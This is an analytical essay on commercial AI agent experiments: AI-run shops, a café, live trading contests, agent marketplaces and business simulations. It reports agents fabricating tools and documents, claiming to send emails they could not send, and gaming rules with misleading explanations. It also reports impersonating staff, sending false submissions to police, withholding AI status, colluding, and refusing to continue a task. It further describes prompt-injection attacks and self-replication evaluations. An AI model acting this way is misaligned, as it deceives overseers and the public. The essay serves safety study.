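A developer who wants a better shopkeeper will be tempted to reward profit during training, as Anthropic suggested after phase one. That might stop the agent from being a pushover, but it might also make it less considerate of the people it deals with. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, voiced a similar worry in August 2026, in remarks that Barmann quotes: "The models are increasingly being trained to be more ruthless and follow goals." Profit-seeking agents colluded in later simulations, which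 is some evidence for this worry. Developers who train away an agent's generosity should therefore measure its honesty before and after, which they can't do from a shop's accounts.

### A search for misconduct in seven vending machines

Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025) is the best counterexample to the claim that commercial tasks steer research away from safety questions. It covers seven vending machines at AI companies and related firms, with more than 500 users, six language models and over $14,000 in sales. The agents' task was much like Claudius's, but Andon Labs built several ways to catch misbehavior.

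Employees read almost every exchange with customers. The agents also produced far more reasoning, tool requests and messages to one another than people could read, so Andon Labs had other language models monitor them in real time. These monitors saw only short, overlapping stretches of the log, so they often couldn't tell whether a statement was true. Occasionally, the company gave a reasoning model much longer stretches and asked it to look for signs of misbehavior. The company also asked the agents to reflect on their goals every day, and gave them a place to write notes that it said nobody else could see. Employees and monitors read those notes too. This method can reveal hidden aims, but only if the agents believe the notes are private.

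Customers supplied the attacks, usually several a day at each site. Andon Labs acknowledges that this costs some realism.

The search found several cases that the company considers similar to intentional deception. In one, an employee asked an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5 how it used Amazon's website. The agent described a script that logged in to a company account, filled a shopping cart and stopped before the final purchase, but it had no such tool. When the employee challenged it, the agent claimed that the script ran on a hidden server and gave a name and a list of inputs for it. When the employee threatened to replace the agent's model or shut the system down, the agent offered to "stop pre-staging" carts, without admitting that the script didn't exist.

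Forgetfulness can't easily explain that much invention. According to Andon Labs, nearly all the deception it found was made up to please a customer. The agent may have been trying to please here too, but it was answering its supervisor and was under threat by the end, so it may also have made things up to avoid blame. The published exchange doesn't include the agent's reasoning.

In a clearer case, described in the appendix, Petersson asked an agent running on gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model, for the latest monthly safety inspection of its vending machine. No such document existed. In its reasoning, the agent noted that it had no file and couldn't send email, and considered saying that it was still looking. It then made up a report with a date, a finding of no fire hazards and a fake link, and claimed to have emailed a copy. This fabrication is worrying whatever the agent sells, and it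 had no effect on the machine's profit.

Andon Labs found that its agents sought no more power than a growing business needs, including over one another. Over months in a deployment with three agents, the two that ran daily operations never tried to overrule or get around the one that acted as CEO. One agent did create its own board of directors and appoint a trusted customer as chairman. The company describes this as an unexpected result of eagerness to please, not as power-seeking. That is probably correct, since the agent was giving influence away, but it also changed who controls a business without authorization.

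The safety report and Anthropic's article on phase two probably overlap. Some of the agents in the safety report used the business name "Vendings and Stuff", which is what Claudius called its shop, and the CEO agent's talk of "empire" matches Seymour Cash's. Anthropic presents the agents' inflated language mostly as funny, while Andon Labs lists it as a safety finding called "escalation" and explains that it grew as the models talked to each other. In one case, the CEO agent decided that a delay in paying refunds was a "nuclear" crisis and filled its records with meaningless tasks. This is about as close as the real shops come to two reports on the same behavior, and the commercial setting did not prevent Andon Labs from treating that behavior as a safety issue.

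Commercial concerns still shaped parts of the safety report. Its section on misalignment is largely about agents that failed to pursue profit, including one that offered a Tesla Cybertruck for $1 and estimated that its promotion would cost about $493,000 against $40 in revenue. To counter this, the company suggested reminding agents of their profit goal. The report's conclusion begins with the finding that agents are not ready to manage businesses.

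### Luna's store in San Francisco

In April 2026, Andon Labs moved from vending machines to a store. It signed a three-year lease in San Francisco's Cow Hollow neighborhood and gave an agent named Luna $100,000, a corporate card, internet access and an instruction to open a shop and make a profit, according to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026). Luna, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose the stock, set the prices and hired the staff. The store, Andon Market, sells books, candles, games and branded merchandise.

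*On Running a Real Business*, a post written in Luna's voice 13 days after the store opened, claimed that revenue was growing, but by August the store had still not made a profit. In September, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) repeated a local reporter's account of a shop with no customers. The operator doesn't dispute the losses and blames them on high rent and wages.

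Luna's treatment of job applicants is more interesting for safety. It did not tell candidates that they were dealing with an AI unless they asked. According to Metodo Viral, which cites Andon Labs' blog, Luna reasoned that mentioning this at the start of a job posting would confuse candidates and probably scare them off. Luna told the truth when asked, so this is milder than the invented Amazon tool. But it withheld something applicants would obviously want to know because doing so would help it hire, and nobody had to trick it into this. daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF* summarizes Andon Labs' launch post, in which the company disclosed this behavior and presented the store as a safety evaluation.

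*Success* adds that Luna set women's pay $2 an hour below that of the man it hired, and changed the staff handbook after security footage showed an employee looking at a phone. With so few employees, the pay gap could reflect experience or chance. Testing for discrimination would require sending the same agent many matched applications, which is easy in a simulation but hard with one shop.

In August, Andon Labs dismissed a worker on Luna's recommendation after the worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers* reported that the agent "decided to fire one" and described it as the first known case of its kind. Stan's account of the logs is less dramatic. Luna had written an attendance policy months before and then lost track of it. It gave the worker warnings and arranged extra training, but took no further action until Andon Labs told it to search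 its memory for its own rules and consider whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna then recommended dismissal, and humans at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

Barmann also got the impression that people had led Luna to its decision, and Petersson himself said that a human boss would probably have acted much sooner. The episode is therefore weak evidence about whether AI agents are ruthless. It is better evidence about memory, since the agent failed to apply a rule it had written, and it shows how much an operator's prompt can contribute to a decision that headlines later attribute to an AI. Citing the company's own post, Barmann reports that Luna chose a replacement hastily, recommending a possibly underqualified candidate who had missed the first interview.

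Ynetnews reported that other workers called having an AI manager "nauseating and disgusting", a reaction the operator's account leaves out. The company emphasizes its safeguards, above all that it employs the workers itself and guarantees their pay. These safeguards make the experiment more humane, but they also give Luna much less power over its staff than an ordinary manager has.

### Mona's café in Stockholm

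Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm the same month, run by an agent named Mona. Business Today (2026) reports that a display on the wall shows visitors the café's profit, its headline score, in real time. Staff tell customers who notice the concept that an AI runs the place, whereas Luna's applicants did not learn that an AI was in charge.

Journalists disagreed about how the café was doing. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that the café earned 44,000 kronor (roughly $4,700) in the first two weeks. Landymore's headline in May said Mona was driving the café out of business, based on sales of $5,700 and spending of more than $16,000 from a $21,000 budget. Both sets of figures can be right, since PYMNTS counted only income and Landymore also counted spending, much of it on setting up. Tuutti's November report of slow trade makes Landymore's account more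 plausible.

Mona's purchases attracted the most attention. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes the operator's list, which includes 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove and 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The baristas put the strangest items on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame".

PYMNTS mentions, in the same sentence as the eggs, that Mona impersonated two employees in emails to city regulators. The impersonation would belong near the top of a report that assessed Mona's honesty. To classify it properly, an observer would need to know whether the employees had agreed and what Mona thought it would gain.

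The outdoor seating permit is a similar case. Landymore includes it among the tasks that Mona handled well. But Random Chaos' *AI-run Stockholm cafe wastes supplier and police time, raising experiment ethics*, a summary of Willison's criticism, reports that Mona sent the police a made-up sketch of a street it had never seen. An observer who records only permits would therefore count the application as a success and miss the false submission to the police. Willison objects to the experiment on ethical grounds because suppliers and police officers had to spend time on Mona's mistakes.

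The reports also conflict over an event for 150 people. Nextgov's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026) reports that Mona booked it and forgot to tell someone. InternetUA's *Закупив помідори і яйця. Як ШІ керує шведською кав’ярнею* (2026), a Ukrainian article, reports that Mona warned a barista about an event that nobody had planned. The first would be a memory failure and the second a hallucination, and only the logs could establish which happened.

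Some harms would not show up in either profit figures or a search for deception. InternetUA quotes a researcher at Stockholm's KTH Royal Institute of Technology who asks who would be to blame if a customer got food poisoning. This question about liability and supervision comes up more naturally in a café than in a laboratory test.

Andon Labs and the press disagree less about the facts than one might expect. The company itself published Luna's silence toward applicants, its forgotten policy and many of Mona's blunders. Reporters added the workers' opinions, the empty shop and the burden on outsiders. Yet coverage of both businesses keeps returning to whether they make money, despite the café's stated ethical purpose. This looks more like journalists choosing what to emphasize than Andon Labs hiding problems, although the company may have encouraged the focus on money by mounting a live profit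 counter on the wall.

### From shops to a platform

In September 2026, Andon Labs opened the software behind its shops to outsiders under the name Pion. Users can hand an existing business, or an idea for a new one, to persistent agents with access to email, telephones, banking and a web browser. Pion is a research preview with a waitlist, and the company was still inviting business owners to join in late November, according to the Korean report *AI로 카페·마켓 굴려본 안돈 랩스, '파이온' 대기자 모집…"사업, AI에 맡겨보실래요?* (유, 2026).

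Andon Labs' explanation for releasing Pion is one of the better replies to the charge that commercial tasks displace safety research. *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (technews, 2026) summarizes it in Japanese. The company has spent about two years asking when AI systems will be able to acquire resources in the real world on their own, and it worries that a misaligned AI could use its earnings for other ends. On this view, profit is a safety measurement because it shows how close agents are to a dangerous capability. The company reports that the best models could run a vending machine at a profit by the end of 2025, but that the store and the café still lose money.

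This is a good reason to record profit, but as with Vending-Bench, it applies to measuring capability, not propensity. Andon Labs now also has a business interest in the question it researches, since Pion's customers will presumably want agents that make money. The company acknowledges that large numbers of unattended businesses would cause more accidents, and argues that powerful automated monitoring has to come first. Pion could produce far more safety evidence than two shops can if the company publishes what those monitors find across many kinds of business, but publishing mainly earnings would strengthen the charge that commercial tasks draw research away from safety.

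### What single shops with human approval cannot show

The largest problem is that nobody ran a second copy of any of these shops with only one thing changed. Between the phases of Project Vend, Claudius got new models, tools and instructions, as well as a manager, while its customers grew bored with asking for discounts. Anthropic admits that there was no clean break between the phases. Its views on which changes helped are informed guesses. Nextgov reports that Andon Labs replaced Google's Gemini with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at the café to compare how they ran the business, but the season was also changing and the novelty of the place was wearing off.

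The role of profit is especially hard to judge because no one ran the same agent in the same shop without telling it to make money. An agent recruiting volunteers for a charity might have kept quiet toward applicants for the same reason Luna did, although Luna's silence looks like a product of commercial pressure. Most of the lies described in the safety report seem to have come from a tendency to please, which any assistant might have.

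Counts are missing as well. Andon Labs reports "multiple cases" of apparent deception without saying how many messages it examined, so nobody can calculate a rate. Its finding of no excessive power-seeking is also weaker than it sounds. Suppose that each of the seven machines independently had a probability $p$ of showing such behavior during the study, and that the monitors would have caught it every time. The highest value of $p$ that would still produce seven clean records at least 5 percent of the time is:

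$$(1-p)^7 = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/7} \approx 0.35$$

Seven clean records are compatible with a tendency that appears in about a third of such deployments. The real uncertainty is greater because several machines may have shared a model and the monitors were imperfect.

Human approval also limits the evidence. In the vending machine trials, a person had to complete every purchase. This stopped an order after customers impersonated an Andon Labs employee on Slack and persuaded an agent to sell MacBooks for $5 each. Human approval also stopped an agent's email to MIT about licensing algorithms for a customer who pretended to have a million dollars. These cases show what an agent attempts, but not whether it would have noticed the mistake, covered it up or made it worse after losing real money. An agent that knows a human will check its orders may also take less care, or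 behave better, than it would unsupervised.

Fortune (2026) reports that Petersson describes the businesses as having no human "decision-makers", and the company's Y Combinator profile calls safety from humans in the loop "a mirage". Yet humans prompted, reviewed and carried out the most famous decision in any of these shops, the dismissal of an employee. They were right to be involved, because a person's job was at stake. But their involvement means the dismissal is evidence about people and an AI working together, and can't show how Luna would have managed its staff alone.

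## Live trading contests and bargaining between agents

In trading contests and agent marketplaces, organizers run many agents side by side and let them complete deals alone. This largely avoids two weaknesses of the real shops, which lack a second copy for comparison and rely on human approval.

### Alpha Arena

Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* sets out the rules of Alpha Arena, a contest in which language models trade with real money. Nof1, the startup that runs it, gave each of six models $10,000 and a single goal, to "maximize PnL" (profit and loss). The agents traded perpetual futures, contracts for betting on a price to rise or fall. Leverage let them hold positions worth many times the money they put up. Every two or three minutes, a program sent each agent the latest prices and its account details, and the agent chose to buy, sell, hold or close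 a position. All six had the same instructions and data, and no access to news.

| | Season 1 | Season 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 17 days, October–November 2025 | Two weeks, November–December 2025 |
| Entrants | Six models | Eight models, each in four contests |
| Stake | $10,000 each | $10,000 each per contest, $320,000 in all |
| Market | Cryptocurrency futures | Tokens that track US technology stocks |
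| Best result | Qwen3-Max, +22% | Grok 4.20, +35% in one contest |
| Profitable results | 2 of 6 | 6 of 32 |
| Change in total money | About −28% | About −33% |

Season 1.5 is still the latest. Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026) reported in late November 2026 that Season 2 had not begun.

Nof1 ranks the agents by their returns. In Season 1, DeepSeek v3.1 came second, gaining 5 percent, and the four below it lost between 31 percent (Claude Sonnet 4.5) and 63 percent (GPT-5). Season 1.5 had four contests with different instructions. One used an improved version of the standard prompt, one told agents to protect their capital and trade less, one showed them how their rivals were doing, and one had them trade with high leverage. Nof1 called the contest that showed rivals' results "Situational Awareness", but the name does not refer to whether a model knows it is being tested.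 Grok 4.20 won that contest with 158 trades, while Qwen made 1,418 under the same prompt, according to ThinkAdvisor (2026).

One of Nof1's two stated goals for Season 1 was to shift the culture of AI research away from exam-like benchmarks and toward real-world ones. Sina reports that the contest drew more than 50 million views on social media.

### Why a few good weeks prove little

Less than three days into Season 1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was up 23 percent, slightly more than Qwen's winning return two weeks later. Claude finished the season down 31 percent.

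A rough calculation shows how much luck is involved. When Claude was up 23 percent, it held positions worth about $91,000 on an account of $12,300, or 7.4 times its money. If cryptocurrency prices move by 2 percent on a typical day, such an account moves by about 15 percent. Good and bad days partly cancel, so over 17 days the typical random swing is $\sqrt{17}$ times the daily one. Now suppose that an agent is skilled enough to gain 1 percent a day on average, and ignore compounding:

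$$\frac{\text{expected gain}}{\text{typical random swing}} = \frac{17 \times 1\%}{\sqrt{17} \times 15\%} \approx \frac{17\%}{62\%} \approx 0.27$$

If the swings follow a bell curve, this excellent trader would still lose money in about 39 percent of seasons, compared with 50 percent for a trader with no skill and no fees to pay. The season would have to last 900 days for the expected gain to reach twice the random swing, a common standard of evidence. If six unskilled agents traded independently at this level of risk, the chance that at least one would gain 22 percent or more by luck would be above 90 percent.

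The losses are more informative than the ranking. ThinkAdvisor cites the blog Flat Circle, which tracked 11 such contests and found that the median model made money in only two. Agents in the same contest trade the same assets in the same weeks, so their results aren't independent, but losses this common suggest that fees and poor timing gradually reduce the account balances. Nof1 warned that early successes might be luck and that one season was not enough to identify the best model.

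### What the trading logs could show

Each agent in Season 1 had to state its reasons for every trade, its confidence, the amount at risk and an exit plan. The plan contained a target price, a stop loss (a price at which to sell and accept the loss) and a condition that would make the agent abandon the trade. Nof1 published these statements along with the agents' reasoning, which makes several safety checks possible.

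| Question | Possible check | What Nof1 has reported |
|---|---|---|
| Does the agent respect risk limits? | Compare the stated risk with what the position could lose | Large differences between models in the size of their bets |
| Does it report honestly? | Look for stated reasons that contradict its reasoning | One contradiction, in a test before launch, and confidence scores that seemed unrelated to results |
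| Does it keep to its plan? | Count early exits and unexplained changes | Gemini 2.5 Pro closed trades early more often than others in trial runs |

One published trade illustrates such a check. Claude bought 0.62 bitcoin at $108,026 with a stop loss at $106,361, so it stood to lose about $1,032, excluding fees. It had stated a risk of $997, and most of the difference came from a slight rise in the price before the purchase went through. Claude then kept to its plan through 443 consecutive decisions, until the price reached Claude's target and the position closed automatically. An analyst could repeat this check for every trade by every model.

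The contradiction in the table came from Gemini 2.5 Flash. During that test, Nof1 temporarily barred agents from choosing "hold" more than three times in a row. The model wrote in its internal reasoning that it could not hold a fourth time. It then issued a command to set a new trading plan, gave a neutral explanation in the field for its thoughts, and went back to holding. Nof1 calls this rule-gaming and deception. It resembles the kiosk agent's split order, and a ranking by returns would show neither.

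Nof1's response to a commercial problem was more thorough. Its agents were trading so often that fees ate up their gains, so it rewrote the prompt to require explicit exit plans and encourage fewer, larger trades. The comparisons Sina lists for future seasons involve news, longer contests, longer reasoning and simple strategies such as buying and holding, and none would follow up the rule-gaming. This fits the claim that commercial tasks steer the choice of fixes, although a startup that plans to sell trading tools might never have done safety research anyway. Nof1 required the exit plans to improve returns, but they also let outsiders check whether an agent does what it said it would.

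Outside analysts seem to have used the logs mainly to study returns and trading habits. *Emergent Behaviors of Artificial Intelligences in Constrained and Unconstrained Financial Environments*, a student paper by Lu, examined overtrading and volatility in Season 1.5. In records that run slightly past the contest's end, DeepSeek lost about half its stake under the standard prompt and gained 7 percent under the cautious one. It also paid 47 percent more in fees under the cautious prompt, which had told it to trade less. Lu treats the fees as a drag on returns, but a safety researcher would want to know whether the agent was disregarding its instructions. The higher fees alone don't show that it was, because fees depend on the size of trades as well as their number. In the five days for which Lu had counts, DeepSeek made about 900 trades under the cautious prompt and 1,080 under the standard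 one.

### Two markets run by agents

Agents in a bargaining experiment have to talk to each other, so they have far more chances to mislead than traders on an exchange, who deal mostly with prices.

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 of the company's employees let AI agents buy and sell their belongings for a week in December 2025. Claude first interviewed each employee about what they wanted to trade, at what prices and in what style, and the answers went into their agent's system prompt. Each agent had $100 to spend. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on Slack without consulting the employees.

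Anthropic ran four copies of this market at once. In two, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the other two, each agent had an even chance of running on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. Employees exchanged goods based on the deals made in one of the all-Opus copies, but didn't learn which copy was real until they had completed a survey about all four. Because Anthropic assigned the models at random, it could measure the effect of a better agent.

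Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, simulated a market entirely in software, in a project led by Microsoft. The larger version has 100 customer agents and 300 business agents, which represent Mexican restaurants or building contractors. A customer agent searches for businesses, asks them questions, receives proposals and pays for one. The headline score is consumer welfare, which adds up the following quantity over all purchases:

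$$U = V \times F - P$$

Here $P$ is the price, and $V$ is the value to the customer, set at twice the average price of the items. $F$ is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. Suppose a customer wants a dish that usually costs $10, at a restaurant with live music. An agent that buys it for $9 scores 11 if the restaurant has live music and −9 if it doesn't. Bansal and colleagues ran each experiment five times.

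### How good the deals were

In the real copy of Project Deal, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. In the mixed copies, people represented by Opus completed about two more deals on average than people represented by Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, substantial differences given the median price of $12. One broken folding bike sold for $65 with Opus as the seller's agent and $38 with Haiku. People who asked their agents to bargain aggressively got no significant benefit from it.

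In Magentic Marketplace, the best models came close to the maximum possible welfare when the software gave them the three best-matching businesses. But when the number of search results rose from 3 to 100, welfare fell by 4 percent with GPT-4o, 44 percent with GPT-5 (which ran with minimal reasoning) and 65 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. Agents accepted the first proposal they received between 60 and 100 percent of the time, so a business gained more from answering quickly than from offering a better deal.

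These findings are mostly about capability. But the tendency to take the first offer could also matter outside markets, for example when an agent chooses between medical suppliers or job applicants.

### Manipulation, fairness and losses that people missed

Bansal and colleagues tested manipulation by adding fake credentials, fake reviews, scare stories about competitors, or prompt injection (text that poses as an instruction to the agent) to the descriptions of some businesses. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune. With GPT-4o and two small open models, prompt injection often redirected every payment to the manipulator. Resistance to familiar tricks may not extend to strange ones. In *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents*, Huang, Payne and colleagues (2026) used absurd arguments to get GPT-5 agents to accept some losing deals.

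In both studies the researchers set up the deception, so the results show how well agents resist manipulation, as in the reporters' test of Claudius, rather than how honest they are themselves. Bansal and colleagues attribute the losses in their market to agents' mistakes rather than to misaligned incentives. This is partly a result of the design, because each customer agent's instruction matched its customer's interests. The business agents could have made false claims unprompted, but none of the study's main measures counts such claims.

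Anthropic concludes from Project Deal that people with the weaker agent, Haiku, didn't seem to notice their disadvantage, which is the project's most worrying result. On a scale from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), participants gave deals by Opus agents an average of 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 those with Haiku.

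That is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. With only 28 people, at least 20 would have had to prefer Opus for the result to be statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. The average could also be near 4 even if some deals were unfair in opposite directions. If the finding holds up, it matters for safety as well as equality, because owners who can't tell that an agent is serving them badly are unlikely to correct it.

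Honesty received much less attention. While negotiating a day out with an employee's dog, one agent wrote that it had been busy moving into a new home. Anthropic suspects the model was playing the part of a human, and a footnote mentions such inventions as a risk for real deployments. The claim probably wasn't deception, since the agent had little to gain, but the same records could reveal clearer cases. The interviews show what sellers said about their goods and the lowest price they would accept, so an analyst could check every claim such as "I can't go below $50" across the 782 deals in the four markets. Anthropic had Claude read all the interviews to find out who had asked for aggressive bargaining. It could have searched for false statements in a similar way, but the published results don't include such a search.

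### What markets add to shops, and what neither records

Alpha Arena's agents commit to a numerical plan before they act, which shopkeeping agents rarely do. When Claudius went back to offering discounts in Project Vend, observers had to guess whether it had forgotten its plan. A trading agent is shown its plan again at every new decision, so forgetting is a much less plausible explanation for breaking it. Bargaining experiments also record both sides of a conversation, including what each agent knew when it spoke. Season 1.5 of Alpha Arena put the same models under different kinds of pressure, so an analyst could check whether agents broke more rules when they could see their rivals' results, though the answer would be tentative because each model had only one run in each contest.

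Goal stability is still largely unobserved. The agents in Season 1 couldn't see their past decisions and got fresh instructions every few minutes, so their goals had little chance to drift even over 17 days. In the shops, changes of model and instructions would have obscured any drift. Agents could hardly acquire resources without instruction in Alpha Arena, where they could only buy, sell, hold or close positions. In the shops, such behavior was hard to distinguish from the job itself.

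There is equally little evidence on shutdown. Andon Labs saw no resistance in its vending machines, but Nof1 and Anthropic describe no test in which someone ordered an agent to stop in the middle of a profitable trade or negotiation. They also don't report comparing agents that had more clues that they were in an experiment with agents that had fewer. Safety can be studied through trading, since other researchers have used simulated stock trading to measure goal drift and to show a model trading on inside information.

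## Simulated businesses scored on profit

Many of the newer commercial tests for agents are simulations, which researchers can rerun whenever they want, unlike a real café or a season of live trading. The best known is Vending-Bench, which Andon Labs published in February 2025.

### How Vending-Bench works

The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day to operate one vending machine. It can't touch the machine, so a second agent stands in for a human worker who stocks the slots, collects the cash and changes the prices. Making a sale takes five steps:

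1. The agent uses a real search engine to find out which products sell well and which wholesalers are nearby.
2. It emails a wholesaler. The next day, OpenAI's GPT-4o writes the reply, using facts about the real company.
3. The agent orders by email, giving quantities, a delivery address and an account number to charge. The goods arrive a few days later.
4. It tells the second agent what to put in the machine and at what price.
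5. Once a day, a formula works out the sales. GPT-4o has given each product a normal price, a normal level of sales and an elasticity, which is how strongly sales fall as the price rises. With an elasticity of 2, for example, a price 10 percent above normal costs roughly 20 percent of sales. The program also adjusts for the weekday, the season, the weather and the variety on offer, and adds some random noise.

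Every action moves the clock forward by between five minutes and five hours. A run ends after 2,000 messages, or sooner if the agent can't pay the fee for ten days in a row. The headline score is:

$$\text{net worth} = \text{cash} + \text{cash left in the machine} + \text{unsold stock at wholesale price}$$

Backlund and Petersson tested nine models and one person, who knew nothing about the task beforehand and played for five hours. The person finished with $844. Two models did better on average, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with $2,218 and o3-mini with $907, but every model had runs that went badly wrong.

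### What the average left out

In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet assumed that an order had arrived when it hadn't. It failed to stock the machine, concluded that the business had collapsed and declared it closed. When the $2 fee kept coming out of its account, it reported the charge to the FBI as a cybercrime. The program repeatedly prompted it to continue its mission, but it refused, writing that the business was dead and the matter now belonged to law enforcement.

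By its own count, the agent still had $476, which is also the lowest score among Sonnet's five runs. GPT-4o averaged $335 and Claude 3.5 Haiku $373, so an agent that abandoned its job within three weeks outscored the average run of two models that mostly carried on and lost money.

Incompetence is a likelier explanation for this episode than a failure of goal stability, even though reminders didn't help. The agent had a false belief about its situation, and a human manager who thought a closed business was still being charged might also have stopped trading and called the authorities. Backlund and Petersson printed the episode at length and looked into causes, which is more than Anthropic reported doing after Claudius's identity crisis. They found that most of the failures began with a misread delivery. They also found only a weak correlation (0.167 across the nine models) between the day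 a model's memory filled up and the day its sales stopped.

Haiku's worst messages would matter more in the real world. It acted as if a supplier had taken its money and sent nothing, although the goods had arrived. It wrote to the supplier every day with shorter and shorter deadlines, and eventually demanded $30,926.50 within one second. The threats affected the score only through the time they wasted.

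One of the paper's side experiments is close to what a safety researcher would want. Backlund and Petersson ran GPT-4o mini with daily fees of $0, $2 and $5, changing nothing else. At $5, all the runs ended within 100 simulated days. At $0, the agent sold no more than before, and seemed to get stuck waiting for the next day. This is a controlled change in the pressure to earn money, but they compared only units sold. Someone could have searched the agent's emails from these runs to see whether bluffs and threats became more common as the fee rose.

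### Vending-Bench 2 and the $63,000 estimate

Andon Labs' second version lasts a simulated year. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, this version adds dishonest suppliers, late or failed deliveries, and customers who demand refunds. The main score is now the bank balance at the end of the year, averaged over five runs, so stock left in the storeroom doesn't count.

The refunds matter for safety because an agent can now promise one to a customer, never pay it and end the year with a higher score. Andon Labs has caught agents lying and fixing prices in these simulations.

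*AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (Vending Times, 2026) describes an August test in which three models ran competing vending machines on a simulated busy San Francisco street. Claude Opus 5 had the highest average balance, $11,182. That is about 18 percent of the roughly $63,000 that Andon Labs estimates a strong human strategy could make in the year, but the comparison is rough because rivals take some of one another's customers. Anthropic and OpenAI have both released newer models since the test.

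Whether agents are better than humans at this task depends on which human they are compared with. In early 2025, models overtook a beginner's score of $844 in the first version. The $63,000 figure is an estimate of what a skilled player could reach in the second. Either comparison alone could give a reader quite the wrong idea of how close agents are to running a business.

### Does profit already measure resource acquisition?

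If every profit ranking were also a safety result, the charge that commercial tasks displace safety questions would be much weaker. Backlund and Petersson's reasons partly support seeing profit rankings this way. They mainly wanted to measure long-term coherence, meaning whether a model can keep doing simple things sensibly for a long time, but the link between acquiring capital and dangerous AI was an additional reason.

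Evaluators had already treated the ability to gain resources as dangerous. Barnes's *More information about the dangerous capability evaluations we did with GPT-4* describes early tests by ARC, a nonprofit that worked with OpenAI and Anthropic. ARC focused on whether models could gain resources by themselves and evade human oversight. Vending-Bench covers only the first ability, since its simulation has no overseer to evade.

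The founders also describe the test differently on different occasions. In a May 2026 conference talk, Petersson introduced it with the question "Can AI's run a business?" and asked whether progress in coding carries over to other work. *Autonomous Organizations*, a Cognitive Revolution interview with both founders, introduces their real vending machines as a way to explore safety challenges.

The chance that an agent gains resources nobody asked it to gain depends on its propensity as well as its capability:

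$$P(\text{gains them unasked}) = P(\text{tries unasked}) \times P(\text{succeeds} \mid \text{tries})$$

A profit score is evidence only about how likely an agent is to succeed at causing harm if it tries. Suppose that agent A tries in one deployment out of 1,000 and succeeds in 90 percent of its attempts, while agent B tries in one out of ten and succeeds in 30 percent. A's overall chance of causing harm in a deployment is 0.09 percent and B's is 3 percent, about 33 times higher. A profit ranking would put A first and make it look more dangerous than B.

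Capability still limits how often agents can accumulate more than their owners want. If agents almost never succeed, it hardly matters how often they try, and in early 2025 that was a fair reading of Vending-Bench. But the limit becomes less informative as agents improve, because once they succeed most of the time, the outcome depends almost entirely on how often they try. Vending-Bench can't measure that because its system prompt has told agents to "do whatever it takes" to maximize the final balance, so no amount of accumulation could count as more than the owner wanted.

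A small change that would help is for the owner to ask for $2,000 and tell the agent to stop there, while leaving it with a credit line and a list of willing suppliers. Anything the agent gathered after reaching $2,000 would go beyond its instructions.

RepliBench, a set of tests that the UK's AI Security Institute published in 2025, treats obtaining resources as one of four steps toward the danger of an AI system that copies itself and keeps running outside human control. The other three are getting hold of the model's weights (the numbers that define it), copying them to new computers, and staying in operation there. The institute divided the four steps into 86 tasks. The models it tested could rent computers from cloud providers but had trouble passing identity checks.

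In these tasks the agent also receives instructions, so RepliBench measures capability too. Its advantage over Vending-Bench is that its results show where a dangerous plan would fail. A low balance in Vending-Bench might mean that an agent can't raise money, or only that it is bad at choosing or pricing products, and such an agent might still be good at fraud.

### Seven successors

Several teams built larger simulated businesses in 2026. *RetailBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models a supermarket, *Market-Bench* (Zheng, Duan and colleagues, 2026) has 20 agents compete as retailers, and *CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) simulates a software company. *Business Arena* (Pan, Lian and colleagues, 2026) and *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026), from two teams at Alibaba, simulate online trade. Fan and colleagues also describe a similar test called YC-Bench.

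| Benchmark | Business | Length | Headline score | Honesty, rule-keeping or goal stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RetailBench | One supermarket | 180 days | Final net worth, along with days survived | None; the nearest measure is whether the agent returns to products it acted on |
| Market-Bench | 20 competing retailers | Six rounds | Total profit | None; slogans earn credit for appealing to buyers |
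| CEO-Bench | Subscription software company | 500 days | Final cash | None among the main results |
| YC-Bench | Startup with rule-based clients | One year | Accumulated balance | Fan and colleagues list adversarial parties but no measure of honesty |
| Business Arena | Cross-border wholesale shop | Many simulated days | Final net worth | Fines for trading without approval; share of factual replies to buyers |
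| E-Commerce Bench | Up to four online stores | 365 days | Final total assets | "Fraud avoidance" |
| AutoVend | 20 vending machines | 180 days | Final net assets | Fines for selling expired goods |

The papers give direct evidence that the task spread. Fan and colleagues write that Vending-Bench "established the line" of business simulations that includes their own. Chen and colleagues credit it with a first step toward testing agents over long periods, and the RetailBench, Business Arena and AutoVend papers all compare their work with it. Most of the papers also criticize Vending-Bench as too narrow or too easy to manipulate, so they are improving on its design rather than copying it.

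Market-Bench seems to have got the idea from Vending-Bench indirectly, through Project Vend, Anthropic's office shop. Zheng and colleagues cite Project Vend but not Vending-Bench. They open by saying it is unclear how well language models can "manage and acquire economic resources", the same phrase Anthropic used to describe what the shop would test. Anthropic called the shop a logical next step after Vending-Bench.

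In the introductions to the six papers, no team repeats Backlund and Petersson's safety argument that earning capital matters in scenarios of dangerous AI. The teams present their simulations as tests of planning, adaptation and commercial skill. This is probably the clearest sign so far that a commercial task can change which questions get asked, since the researchers adopted the setting and the score but left out one of the original reasons for them.

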